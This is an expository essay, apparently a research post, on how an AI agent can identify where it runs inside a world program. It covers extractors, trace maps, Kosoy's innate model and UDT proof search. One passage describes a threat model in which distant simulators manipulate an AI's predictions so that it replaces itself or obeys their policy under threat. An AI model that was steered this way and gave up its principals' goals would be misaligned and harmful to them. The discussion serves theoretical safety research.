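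Data also meets the criterion wherever it is stored, so a backup of the camera's recording counts as well as the camera in use. Christiano wants the address to point to the network of causes that makes up a train of thought, which would exclude a backup but require specifying where the network ends. Another commenter asks whether an old memory that takes a long time to recall belongs to the present moment of experience, and if so, why a notebook on the desk does not.

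### Extractors that do the computing themselves

The definition doesn't require an extractor to use the world it reads. The stand-in agent A from the test worlds has no camera, so let its data be the list of totals it passes through: 1, 3, 6 and so on up to 500,000,500,000. In the calling and ignoring worlds, a short extractor can read the variable `total` after each pass through the loop. In the rewritten world, B's totals begin with 1,000,000 and 1,999,999, so A's list never appears, but an extractor can recover it by subtracting each of B's earlier totals from the last one and reversing the order. This takes slightly more code, and the extractor now does a little of the computation itself.

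The extractor at the far end of this scale contains A, runs it and returns the totals without reading the world at all. It succeeds in every world, including the constant one, so the criterion never gives a plain "no", and the agent can only ask how long the shortest extractor is. No program can compute that length in general, but a program can approach it from above by trying more extractors for longer, which keeps the criterion within Leike and Hutter's limit.

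An extractor that ignores the world must fully describe s, so its length is at least K(s), up to a constant. For the list of totals, A's 120-character text puts a rough upper limit of 1,000 bits on K(s). If an extractor can read `total` in the calling world with 50 bits, it has about 2^950 times the weight of one that runs A itself. A spurious match therefore carries a heavy penalty within a single world.

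The penalty can vanish when the extractors are paired with different worlds. The calling world's program includes A's 1,000 bits of text, but the constant world's program doesn't. The constant world and the extractor that runs A are together about as long as the calling world and the extractor that reads `total`, because each pair includes A's text once. Which world the agent believes in then depends on a few bits of incidental code, which vary with the programming language.

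The criterion does better when the world produces the agent without listing its code. Suppose the agent's program is a billion bits long and nothing much shorter generates its data, apart from the 2,000-bit physical pair. A pair whose extractor contains the agent's code is then nearly a billion bits longer than the physical pair. But an extractor combined with the constant world can instead contain the physics, ignore the constant world, simulate the physical one and read the camera there. This pair is longer than the physical pair only by the length of the constant world's program and a little connecting code.

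For any data s, we can pair the shortest world program p₀ with an extractor that contains the shortest program for s. The total length is K(s) + |p₀| + c′, and no pair that produces s can be shorter than K(s) − c, where c and c′ are constants. Moving the whole world into the extractor therefore adds at most |p₀| + c + c′ bits, however many observations there are. Address length is a good guide to which description of the data to believe, but it gives only a fixed, machine-dependent preference about which part of the description is the world.

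Cameras and brains don't store their data in the variables of fundamental physics, so any useful extractor has to do some translating. Allowing extractors only to copy bits would rule this out, and giving them very little time to run could too. Someone therefore has to decide how much translating is too much. The same decision comes up for maps between whole computations.

### Programs that print the agent's own history

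The opposite extreme is to put everything into the world program. A critic of Christiano's proposal points out that a world and a pointer together determine the observer's mental state, so the state alone cannot be more complex than the two combined. The extractor can then be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the theory seems to favour solipsism. Christiano replies that the shortest program for the mental state probably simulates the universe and then points to the observer, so it still contains the universe. The critic doubts that all of modern physics is implicit in the mind of Socrates, and suggests that a smaller invented world might give a shorter description of that mind.

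The joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analyse uses hypotheses of this form, each generating the whole history of actions and percepts. Meulemans and colleagues call any reasoner with such hypotheses an "embedded Bayesian agent". None of these hypotheses includes an extractor, so they may seem not to need addresses.

A single program that simulates a physical universe still contains an extractor, because it has to print this agent's actions and percepts in order and leave out everything else that happens. The inequality for the counting world applies here too, so the shortest single program and the shortest pair of world program and extractor differ in length by at most a constant. The agent's address still adds to the program's length, although the agent can no longer tell which bits encode it.

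This is harmless for prediction, and it avoids the need to define an extractor. It doesn't help an agent that wants to know whether its computation also runs elsewhere, or what would happen if someone moved it to another computer, because the printed history contains only what this agent did and perceived. To answer such questions, the agent would have to find the simulated universe inside the program and locate itself there, which is the original problem.

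The joint prior has one advantage over a prior that describes the agent and its environment separately. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture that gives a policy π and an environment ν the weight 2^−K(π) · 2^−K(ν), where K is again the length of the shortest description. This weight counts the full description of the policy in addition to that of the environment. A joint program can instead describe a universe in which the agent arises and give the agent's address there. If the agent is complicated, that address may be far shorter than a description of its policy. Up to a constant factor, the joint prior gives every history at least as much probability as the separate mixture does.

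### The case against paying for an address

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, propose an alternative in which the agent works out which programs a physical hypothesis runs, instead of adding the complexity of a bridge rule that leads to its data. Kosoy explains the motivation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). When physicists call a theory simple, they mean its equations for particles or fields. The same theory would be extremely complicated if rewritten as equations for the colours of points on somebody's retina, yet AIXI measures simplicity in terms of data like these. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked whether one could treat the agent as Cartesian anyway. Kosoy answered that if the correct hypothesis needs a huge bridge rule, it is no longer simple, so it is unclear why a preference for simplicity should lead to it.

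One drawback is slower learning. Suppose the correct pair has weight 2^−k and predicts every bit with certainty. Call it an error when the agent gives at least half of its remaining weight to the wrong next bit. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−k, so the agent makes at most k errors. An address of 1,000 bits raises that limit by 1,000.

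The 1,000 errors are a fixed total, and a camera delivers that many bits in a fraction of a second. If the errors all came that early, the length of the bridge rule would hardly matter afterward. But the bound limits only the number of errors, not when they happen or how much damage each one does.

In Kosoy's first example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and the image goes black. Beforehand, the AI could consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, after which the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis because a law of nature would need a very contrived exception to respond to one particular camera. But an agent whose hypotheses are about its camera data can describe the condition "all pixels black" briefly.

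Separating the world from the extractor doesn't prevent this. The extractor already has the camera's address, so it can watch for the first black frame and then switch to a simulation of altered physics. If the exception adds 20 bits, the agent considers it about a million times less likely than ordinary physics. Data recorded before the first black frame can't make it any less likely, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then, so the fixed-cost reply fails here. There are also many other exceptions of the same kind.

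In Kosoy's other example, which comes from Christiano, a civilization in a universe with simple laws wants to influence ours. It simulates what an important AI here observes and writes the results somewhere easy to specify, such as its own equivalent of electron spins. The AI's data then has two addresses, a long one that leads through ordinary physics to its camera and a short one that leads to the spins. Kosoy supposes that the description that goes through the simulators is 100 bits shorter overall, which makes the simulation 2^100 times as likely. The simulators also chose this AI on purpose, whereas under ordinary physics it is a coincidence that the agent is this AI and not some other agent or a clump of dust.

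Once the AI believes this, the simulators control its predictions. One view is that the harm should be limited to a few errors, because the first false prediction would refute the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy answers that a single error may be enough. The simulators could make the AI predict something wonderful if it replaces itself with a different program and something terrible if it doesn't. By the time the prediction fails, the AI that could have learned from it is gone. Filan adds that the simulators could threaten a disaster for any departure from their chosen policy, so the AI never departs from it and never finds out whether the threat was real. Kosoy agrees that this makes the problem worse for an agent that chooses actions, because it never tests its predictions about the actions it rejects.

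All this requires that simulators can offer a shorter address, and Christiano and a critic disagree about whether they can in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. The critic imagines that the simulators know everything about the machine running their world except its output rules. With 80 instructions and three options for each, there are 3^80 possible sets of rules, or about 2^127. The critic argues that sensible agents wouldn't spend effort on guessing the rules, because they would never learn whether a guess was right.

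Christiano accepts the limit on guessing but thinks it applies to the wrong comparison. Most output rules produce garbage, so the simulators can ignore them, and they can target many of the remaining rules at once by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a quadrillion cameras. People who build ordinary cameras aren't trying to make the data easy to read off from the underlying machine. If physics were Conway's Game of Life, a simple world of cells that turn on and off, reading a hard drive in it would require a lot of extra machinery, and the simulators could aim for something much simpler. Christiano concedes that an ordinary camera has some advantages, since it exists earlier in history, when there are fewer other things for an extractor to find.

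Neither of them has calculated the two lengths, so whether the simulators have an advantage, and how large it is, remains a matter of judgement. The argument still shows that the inhabitants of a world can deliberately change address lengths, which is unwelcome.

Kosoy also regards the simulation case as a failure of agreement. Robert Aumann proved that reasoners who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions must agree. A person who watches the AI and sees the same evidence has no reason to think that the AI is in a simulation. The AI concludes that it is, because its prior gives less weight to hypotheses that need a longer address to locate its own data, while the person's prior depends on the length of a different address. Kosoy conjectures that agents in the same universe would agree if their hypotheses described the world without favouring anyone's point of view, but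 had not proved it at the time of the interview.

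## Mapping the agent's execution steps onto the world's states

An extractor can find the agent's data even if nothing in the world produced it the way the agent does. Under a stricter criterion, A runs in p only if some part of the world goes through the same steps as A, in the same order. These steps form A's execution trace, the sequence of internal states A passes through in one run. The number of additions done so far and the running total are enough to describe a state of the stand-in agent. Its trace begins (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and goes on for a million additions.

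A world may store these states in some other format, so the criterion uses a map f from states of the chosen part of the world to states of A's machine. Let F be the rule that takes this part from one state to the next, and let G be the same for A's machine. The map embeds A's trace if it sends the part's starting state to A's starting state and

f(F(w)) = G(f(w))

for every relevant state w. Stepping the world and then translating must give the same result as translating and then stepping the machine. F can stand for a fixed number of the world's steps, since a computer may need many ticks for one addition. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) defines physical computation by the same condition, and notes that one machine state usually corresponds to a whole group of physical states.

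The one-run version of the criterion checks only the states the part passes through. The all-inputs version also covers what the part would have done if A had started with another input, such as a different n in A(n). *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the usual reason for checking more than one run, which is that a system whose states we can interpret as 3 × 3 = 9 on one occasion doesn't multiply unless the same interpretation works for other numbers too.

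A world program never gets another input, so "would have done" needs a definite meaning. This is easier for programs than for rocks, because one can pause a program, change a value in its memory and let it continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition for such interventions as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the low-level system, H is the algorithm, i is a change to L, and ω(i) is the matching change to H. The map τ must translate the altered run of L into the altered run of H for every change that ω covers.

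The calling and ignoring worlds pass, with a map that reads the loop's variables. The predicting and constant worlds fail even the one-run version, because each goes through only a few states and A's trace has over a million distinct states. The criterion therefore distinguishes the calling world from the constant world, even though a compiler can turn one into the other.

### A counter that runs every program

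The counting world passes the one-run version too easily. The table uses A(3), which adds 1, 2 and 3 and returns 1 because the total is even. The table's last column shows an unrelated program that counts down from 3 and returns 0.

| Counter in the counting world | State of A(3) | State of the countdown program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | total 0 | 3 |
| 2 | total 1 | 2 |
| 3 | total 3 | 1 |
| 4 | total 6 | 0 |
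| 5 | returns 1 | returns 0 |

If f sends each number in the first column to the entry beside it in the second, every step of the counter matches a step of A(3). The third column works equally well. The counter only has to keep reaching new values, because f can send each new value to whichever entry is needed. In the same way, a map can assign any trace to any part of a world that passes through enough distinct states.

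Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1988 to argue that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes an example in which a rock sits undisturbed from 12:00 to 12:07 and the automaton alternates between two states, "on" and "off". Radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching the rock, so it is never in the same total state twice. Putnam defines "on" as the group of all states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "off" as the group of all its states during the other three. Under these definitions, the rock goes through the automaton's sequence of states.

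Chalmers replies that this reproduces one trace of the automaton but not the automaton itself. The rock fails two requirements for implementation: it must make each transition reliably, even if the surroundings had been slightly different, and it must also have the transitions that don't come up on this run.

This is the all-inputs version of the criterion, and Chalmers shows that it is still surprisingly easy to satisfy. A system needs only a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever one sets it. The constant world has both if we add an idle loop:

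```
def padded():
    x = 1
    for k in range(1, 1000001):
        pass                        # does nothing
    return 10 if x == 1 else 5
```

The loop variable k is the clock and x is the dial. When the dial is at j and the clock at i, the map returns the state of A(j) after i additions, or its final state if A(j) has already finished. If someone sets x to 500 before the loop starts, the map returns the states of A(500). The padded world therefore passes for every input up to a million, although it never adds anything. The counting world also has a dial if its printed output is part of its state, because a mark at the start of the printout stays there.

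This works because A(n) reads its input only once, so each input is another starting state. A clock can't imitate an agent that receives a new camera frame at every step, because a clock doesn't respond to input. But a recorder that stores every frame can, because the map can compute the agent's state from the frames so far. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. He finds it counterintuitive that the first machine implements the second once it has a dial and a memory of its inputs.

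Another proposal, in Anderson and Piccinini's *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the computation as the machine state it maps to. Putnam's rock fails this requirement because its exact physical state carries information about how many times the automaton has switched, and the machine state "on" doesn't. But A never returns to an earlier state, so for a single run the value of a counter carries the same information as A's own state. The counting world therefore meets this requirement, and Anderson and Piccinini's other conditions would have to exclude it.

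### Short maps

The map for the rock is a list written to fit one run, so an obvious fix is to limit the map's length. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* ranks interpretations of a system by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the interpretation. It also requires interpretations to match what would have happened under other inputs.

The rewritten world passes with a short map. B's variable k counts down from 1,000,000, and A's total at the matching step is

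B's total − k × (1,000,000 − k).

After one pass, B's total is 1,000,000 and k is 999,999, so the formula gives 1. After two passes, B's total is 1,999,999 and k is 999,998, so it gives 3. The formula also still works after interventions. If someone adds 7 to B's total halfway through, the translated total is 7 too high from then on, as it would be if someone had added 7 to A's total.

Unfortunately, the counting world has an even shorter map. When the counter is at n, A has done n − 1 additions and A's total is n(n − 1)/2. This map takes 27 characters of Python, compared with 37 for the rewritten world's map. Any length limit that lets in the rewritten world therefore also lets in the counting world, at least in the one-run version. The padded world passes in the same way. The original constant world still fails, because shortening the map doesn't give it more states.

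The counting world passes partly because a formula gives the stand-in agent's state at any step. For an agent without such a formula, a map from a counter can contain the agent's program and run it for the required number of steps. That map is slightly longer than the program. If the program is a billion bits long and maps are limited to a million bits, the counting world fails, while a computer that runs the agent can still pass with a map that describes how its memory is laid out. The limit has to be well below the length of the agent's program, or any world that only counts steps will pass.

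Even then, a map can read the agent's program from the world and run it itself. Suppose a hard drive containing the agent's code sits on a shelf next to a ticking clock. A short map can read the code from the drive and the number of steps from the clock, then run the code for that many steps. By this criterion, the drive and the clock together would count as running the agent.

### Fast maps

A time limit on the map excludes the drive and the clock, since their map has to do all the agent's computation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) proposes a similar restriction in response to the argument that a waterfall can be interpreted as playing chess. Under that interpretation, a program would have to encode the chess position as a starting state of the water and then read a good move from its final state. The paper conjectures that any program that can do this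 could play equally well without the waterfall, using about as much time and memory. It therefore recommends that the translation use a model of computation too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall by itself.

Complexity theorists had already faced a similar difficulty. They call a problem complete for a class if every other problem in the class reduces to it. If reductions between problems solvable in polynomial time could also use polynomial time, every such problem would be complete, because the reduction could solve the original problem itself. They therefore allow the reduction only a tiny working memory.

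This repair also fails for the stand-in agent, because multiplying two numbers is fast, so the counting and padded worlds both pass. If an agent's states can't be predicted much faster than by running it, a fast map can't get them from a counter, and both worlds fail. But it may be hard to prove that an agent has no such shortcut.

The time limit also needs the rule that F covers a fixed number of world steps. The counting world eventually prints a record of A's first step, later a record of its first two steps, and so on. A map can check such a record quickly, because it only has to confirm that each entry follows from the one before. If the map could also skip every counter value that isn't a record of A, it would find A's trace in the counting world without running A.

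Encryption makes a fast map hard to find. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) considers a mind run under this encryption, a case credited to Scott Aaronson. Anyone with the key can translate the computer's states quickly, but translation without it is thought to be infeasible. jessicata argues that moving the key a light-year away, or even destroying it, shouldn't change whether the mind is there.

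If the criterion is only that some fast map exists, jessicata's encrypted mind passes, because a map can have the key built in. Such a map is longer by the length of the key, and nobody may be able to find it. The encrypted mind fails if a single procedure must translate every world quickly. An agent that used this stricter criterion could overlook a copy of itself because somebody had encrypted it.

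Limits on length and time make the one-run check decidable, provided the start time of A's run is also limited. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) maps of at most L bits, so a program can try them all and compare the translated states with A's trace. If the run may begin at any time, the question is only semi-decidable. For the all-inputs version, a program can test every state of the chosen part if there are finitely many. If there are infinitely many, it can discover that a given map fails but may never confirm that it works. A halting oracle could confirm this. Ranking maps by Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, just as ranking extractors by length wasn't.

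### Maps that keep the variables apart

Chalmers's own repair restricts which maps are allowed. It uses a machine whose state is a list of components, which Chalmers calls a combinatorial state automaton, and the map must assign each component to a separate region of the physical system. The map must also give the right transitions for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur in the actual run.

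A has two components, the count of additions and the total. We could try to read the count from the last digits of the counting world's counter and the total from the first digits. This fails because the last digits can affect the first digits only through a carry, which either happens or doesn't, while A's next total depends on the exact count. If we swap the two, the count can't affect the total. We could instead read the total from the printed output and the count from the counter. This works on the actual run, since the last printed string and the counter both encode n. It fails after an intervention, because the next string depends only on the counter, while A's next total also depends on its previous total. The padded world fails because x never changes and so can't hold a running total. The constant world fails as before.

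This is the best result so far against spurious matches, but the rewritten world fails too. When B adds 1 to its total, A adds 1,000,000 at the matching step, and when B adds 2, A adds 999,999. No map can compute A's total from B's total alone, because adding 1 twice and adding 2 once bring B to the same total but would increase A's total by 2,000,000 and 999,999 respectively. The formula that worked earlier combines both of B's variables, which Chalmers's rule forbids.

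Whether this is a fault depends on how much difference in method an agent should accept in a copy of itself. Chalmers worries that the rule may also be too strict for a computer with virtual memory, which moves data around as space becomes free, so that one component may have no fixed region. He suggests first identifying a more complicated machine that includes the memory addresses, and then relating it mathematically to the original one.

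Geiger and colleagues allow variables to be recombined. They compare two circuits that take two pairs of inputs and return true when both pairs match or neither does. One circuit tests each pair and then compares the results. The other tests only the first pair separately and calculates the answer directly from all four inputs. A reversible change of variables turns the second circuit into the first, just as the formula turns B into A. Many people would still deny that the second circuit runs the first one's algorithm.

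Allowing every such change brings back the triviality problem, even when the map has to work for all inputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which shows that for any algorithm that solves a task, some change of variables makes a neural network implement it. The network must give the right outputs, be large enough to fit the algorithm, and lose almost no information between layers. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found these changes of variables very hard to learn, even though they knew the changes existed. Geiger and colleagues still accept the permissive definition because a valid map always gives someone control over the system in principle. They add that a map explains little unless it also predicts what the system will do in new situations. An agent looking for itself would still have to choose which maps to allow.

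Separate regions don't exclude every spurious match either. Chalmers describes a system in which each component stores a copy of the entire previous state. The states then contain enough history for a map to interpret them as any computation, even after an intervention. With three components, the system becomes 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, times larger in 100 steps, so Chalmers is content that it couldn't exist physically. A universal prior offers no such reassurance. If a, b and c are strings, one line of code repeated forever produces this growth:

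`a, b, c = a+b+c, a+b+c, a+b+c`

The prior gives this world a large weight because its program is short. The map from the world's strings to A's states has to contain A's rules, so a limit on the map's length can exclude the map when A is long. A time limit might not exclude it, because the time allowed for reading such enormous strings is also enough to compute A's states.

### Maps fixed in advance

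Putnam's map depends on knowing which states the rock went through. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, Jack Copeland objects that one should first choose how physical states correspond to machine states, and then see whether the system follows the computation. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out that designers work in this order, choosing how to decode a computer's states before it runs.

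The timing makes little difference for a world program. The formula for the counting world and the map for the padded world don't require running either world first, so both worlds still pass. The original constant world fails because it has too few states. If the world and the agent are both deterministic, anyone can work out even a long list of correspondences in advance.

The rule becomes much stronger if every world program must use the same map. Suppose the first 64 bits of memory always contain A's count and the next 64 its total. The counting world fails, since adding 1 to a single number doesn't update both fields correctly. The constant and padded worlds also fail. But the calling world passes only if it stores its variables in exactly those places, and a world that ran A with its variables stored one bit later would fail. Checking a known stretch of memory for A's finite run is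 decidable, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of format. Moving the translation into the world hypothesis avoids this problem, because each hypothesis must then include a translation of its history into the chosen format.

### Kosoy's innate model

Kosoy proposed a theory of this kind in February 2014. In an earlier post, *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy had found Orseau and Ring's model of an agent as part of its environment too general unless the environment was constrained. Kosoy therefore started with a rough model of the agent's surroundings and required the world to obey it for an initial period. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* replaces this fixed period with a gradual penalty and calls the starting model the innate model, N.

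N describes the universe, including the agent, as a sequence of whole numbers. In Kosoy's simplest example, N contains a universal machine with registers for sensory input. The machine must follow its own rules, but N does not restrict what the sensory registers contain. A more detailed N could include some of the environment, or describe the agent as a group of cells in a cellular automaton. Kosoy assumes some such model because nobody can program a machine without some idea of how it works.

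A hypothesis H is a program that calculates each number in the sequence from the earlier ones. Its weight is

2^−L(H) × (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)),

where L(H) is its length in bits and t(H) is the number of steps for which it stays compatible with N. The parameter t is the time for which the agent expects N to hold. If t(H) is much longer than t, the second factor is close to 1, and if it is much shorter, the factor is roughly t(H)/t. A hypothesis that violates N immediately has weight zero.

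Suppose H1 has 100 bits and is compatible for 10 steps, while H2 has 105 bits and is compatible for 1,000.

| Hypothesis | Second factor with t = 100 | Second factor with t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| H2 | 1.000 | 0.632 |

H1's five-bit advantage multiplies its relative weight by 32. With t = 100, H1 weighs about three times as much as H2, despite failing so soon. With t = 1,000, H2 weighs about twice as much as H1. Increasing t further doesn't increase H2's relative weight much, because the second factors can't differ by more than a factor of 100, the ratio of the two compatibility times. H2 can therefore weigh at most 100/32, or about 3.1, times as much as H1.

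This limit matters for the counting world. A commenter on the post asks about a hypothesis that generates 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the first number chosen to agree with N. It is compatible for one step and is far shorter than any realistic physics. Kosoy answers that a large enough t suppresses all hypotheses that fail early, and that the agent can also use its data to reject short ones. But if the correct hypothesis is 1,900 bits longer, the penalty alone can give it more weight only if it stays compatible for more than 2^1,900 steps, however large t is, so in practice the agent would have to rely on its data.

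The constant world stops after a few steps, so it can't supply the endless sequence that N describes. If we extend it by repeating its last state forever, it qualifies as long as N allows the machine to stay in the same state. A short enough program could therefore still have a large weight, as the counting hypothesis does.

This theory still includes a translation. Another objection was that quantum mechanics describes the world in a format so different from that of a classical N that the two could never be compatible. Kosoy replied that H includes both the physics and the rules for translating it into N's format, and that H's length counts both. Quantum mechanics would therefore come with an explanation of how classical objects emerge from it. A long translation makes H longer, so it is penalised much as a long address is.

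Once a hypothesis has produced a history in the right format, a decoder Q reads the agent's code from it, for example by returning the program loaded into the machine at time zero. The agent doesn't have to locate itself, because N specifies where its machine is. The post then evaluates that program by its expected utility, using logical probabilities.

Estimating the second factor is easier than finding t(H). If H is still compatible after 20t steps, the factor is within about two billionths of 1, whatever happens later. A program can therefore calculate the factor to any accuracy if H keeps producing numbers. Determining whether H will keep producing them is a halting problem. The weights are otherwise well defined, but only after someone has chosen N, the decoder and t.

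About two weeks later, Kosoy described four faults in the model. One is that nobody knows how to choose t. Kosoy had conjectured that above some critical value of t, an agent can use what it already knows to learn more, but had no way to calculate that value. If t is too small, the agent can't trust its own mind enough to learn anything.

The model also departs from the idea behind updateless decision theory, which is to choose without first updating on any observations. Preferring worlds that agree with N amounts to updating on the belief that the agent exists and runs on roughly this hardware.

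This is a problem when the agent should care about worlds in which it doesn't exist. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid when asked. An updateless agent pays when asked, because that policy is profitable on average. But if the agent is absent from the world where the reward would be paid, that world doesn't fit N, and the agent may ignore the reward. Kosoy mentions the same difficulty for acausal trade, in which agents that can't affect each other cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

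The last fault is that if the agent discovers N was violated even slightly at a very early time, it loses all grounds for trusting its own mind, like someone who suspects they are a Boltzmann brain. Suppose N describes a human brain down to its elementary particles, and the person then learns they are a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. Their thinking may work just as before, but the model no longer gives them any reason to rely on it. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy had recommended putting as much information as possible into the starting model, which makes this kind of error more likely. Kosoy's next version applied N only to an imagined, ideal copy of the agent and used logical probability to connect that copy to the physical world.

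## Provable dependence of the world's outcome on the agent's output

An agent can work out what its choices change in a world program without first finding itself there. It can try to derive what the world program would return if the agent program returned 1, and what it would return if the agent program returned 0. Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes this approach. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai gives the agent a list of world programs and a utility function over their complete runs. If the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each way it could run.

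The agent's code S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. For each possible output Y, the agent forms beliefs about how the world programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. These beliefs have to cover direct calls to S and also subroutines whose output is only related to that of S. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" would produce these beliefs, and left its design as an open problem.

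The theory is updateless because the agent's observations never change the weights. Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100 and a coin is flipped. On heads, a predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Paying leaves the agent with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. An agent that dropped the tails case after seeing heads would refuse, but a UDT agent pays as long as it concludes that the prediction depends on what S does.

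Ordinary learning still works in UDT, as Dai's other example shows. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white, and the agent is scored logarithmically on the probability it gives that the next ball is red. After one red ball the right answer is 4/9, and UDT gives it without updating. The agent's answer to the history "red" only matters for drawing orders that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The agent never sees this history in the other orders, so they add the same amount to every option. The agent therefore doesn't need to decide which worlds to discard, which was the first reason for wanting a criterion.

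### Slepnev's proof search

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted as cousin_it, replaced Dai's unspecified intuition with formal proofs in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The agent and the world are both ordinary programs without inputs, and the agent has the source code of both. It checks whether each string up to a fixed length is a valid proof that some action implies some utility.

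```
def agent():
    best = None
    for text in strings_up_to(LIMIT):
        found = check(text)         # (a, u) if text proves that
        if found is not None:       # agent() == a implies world() == u
            a, u = found
            if best is None or u > best[1]:
                best = (a, u)
    return best[0] if best else 0
```

The agent reads the world's code but never runs it, so two identical agents in the same world can't get stuck calling each other forever, and the proof search always ends. If the search finds no proof, the agent needs a default, and Slepnev suggests zero or a random action.

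Newcomb's problem looks like this, where action 1 is taking only the closed box and action 2 is taking both:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

If agent() is 1, then box2 is 1,000,000, the last term is 0, and the world returns 1,000,000. If agent() is 2, then box2 is 0, the last term is 1,000, and the world returns 1,000. Both derivations take a few lines, and neither uses the code of agent(). A search with a reasonable limit finds both, so the agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

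One of these two premises must be false, because agent() is a fixed program with a single output. An implication with a false premise is true whatever it concludes. If agent() doesn't return 2, then "if agent() is 2, the world returns 1,000" and "if agent() is 2, the world returns 7" are both true. Slepnev's answer is that the implication the agent acts on can't be true merely because its premise is false, since the agent makes the premise true by returning that action. Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, so the conclusion is also true, and the world returns the value stated in the proof.

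The same argument excludes proofs that action 2 implies too high a value, such as a billion. If the search found such a proof, a billion would be the highest value found and the agent would return 2. But the world would then return 1,000, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false.

This is also why the agent can't discover its own choice in advance. If a short proof established that agent() is 1, a few more lines would prove that action 2 implies an outcome of a billion, since anything follows from a contradiction. Nor can the agent infer that it will choose action 1 because action 1 leads to a better outcome than action 2. It would need to know that the search won't later find a proof linking another action to a still larger outcome. That requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness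 theorem.

All of this guarantees only the payoff for the action taken, not the payoffs for rejected actions. Misleading proofs about rejected actions can make some proof-searching agents choose badly.

### Provable dependence as a criterion

We can separate the relation that the search looks for from the agent that uses it. Fix a limit of L symbols. The outcome of a world program p provably depends on the agent program A if there are two possible outputs a and b, and two different outcomes u and v, such that proofs of at most L symbols establish

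A() = a ⇒ p() = u  and  A() = b ⇒ p() = v.

The two implications can both be true and still lead the agent to choose the worse action. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagines a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Suppose the agent believes that action 1 implies a payment of 1 and action 2 implies a payment of 5. It chooses action 2 and gets 995 less than it could have. Both beliefs are true, the first because the agent did not take action 1.

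The limit L is essential because Peano arithmetic can always prove that A returns 1 by writing out A's run. Given that proof, A() = 0 implies anything, so without a limit every world that halts would depend on A. L has to be long enough for derivations like those in Newcomb's problem but too short for a proof of A's output. Slepnev's agent meets the second condition for its own search, for the reason given above. But in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a later post based on work with Vladimir Nesov, Slepnev calls the limit a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines it.

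Nesov gives another version in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, the sequel to *Controlling Constant Programs*. The agent looks for a function F such that it can prove F(A()) = p() and can prove the value of F for every possible output. In the calling world, F(1) is 10 and F(0) is 5. If F has the same value for every output, the agent has no influence on the outcome. The second condition rules out a function defined as "whatever p returns", which always satisfies the first condition but from which the agent might learn nothing. If two such functions have different values for an output a, the agent can prove that it won't return a, because A() = a would imply two different outcomes.

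For a whole set of worlds, the agent adds up the payments. Let u_p(a) be the payment that A() = a provably implies in world p. The value of output a is

V(a) = Σ_p 2^−|p| · u_p(a).

Slepnev describes a sum of this form in *Another attempt to explain UDT* and notes that worlds the agent can't affect add only a constant. Suppose the constant world has relative weight 8, the calling and ignoring worlds 2 each, and the rewritten world 1. Output 1 is worth 8×10 + 2×10 + 2×7 + 1×10 = 124, and output 0 is worth 8×10 + 2×5 + 2×7 + 1×5 = 109. The constant and ignoring worlds contribute 94 to both totals, so only the calling and rewritten worlds affect which output is better.

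This takes care of the counting world, whose enormous weight multiplies something that no output changes and so cancels.

The sum can also handle an unreliable predictor, which a requirement of perfect correlation would exclude. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right in worlds with 99% of the weight and wrong in the rest. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Within each world, the agent's output implies an exact outcome, and the agent is uncertain only about which world is real. If the predictor is unreliable because it reasons only roughly within a single world, there may be no exact implication to prove, and the agent also needs probabilities for mathematical statements.

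### A world that never mentions the agent

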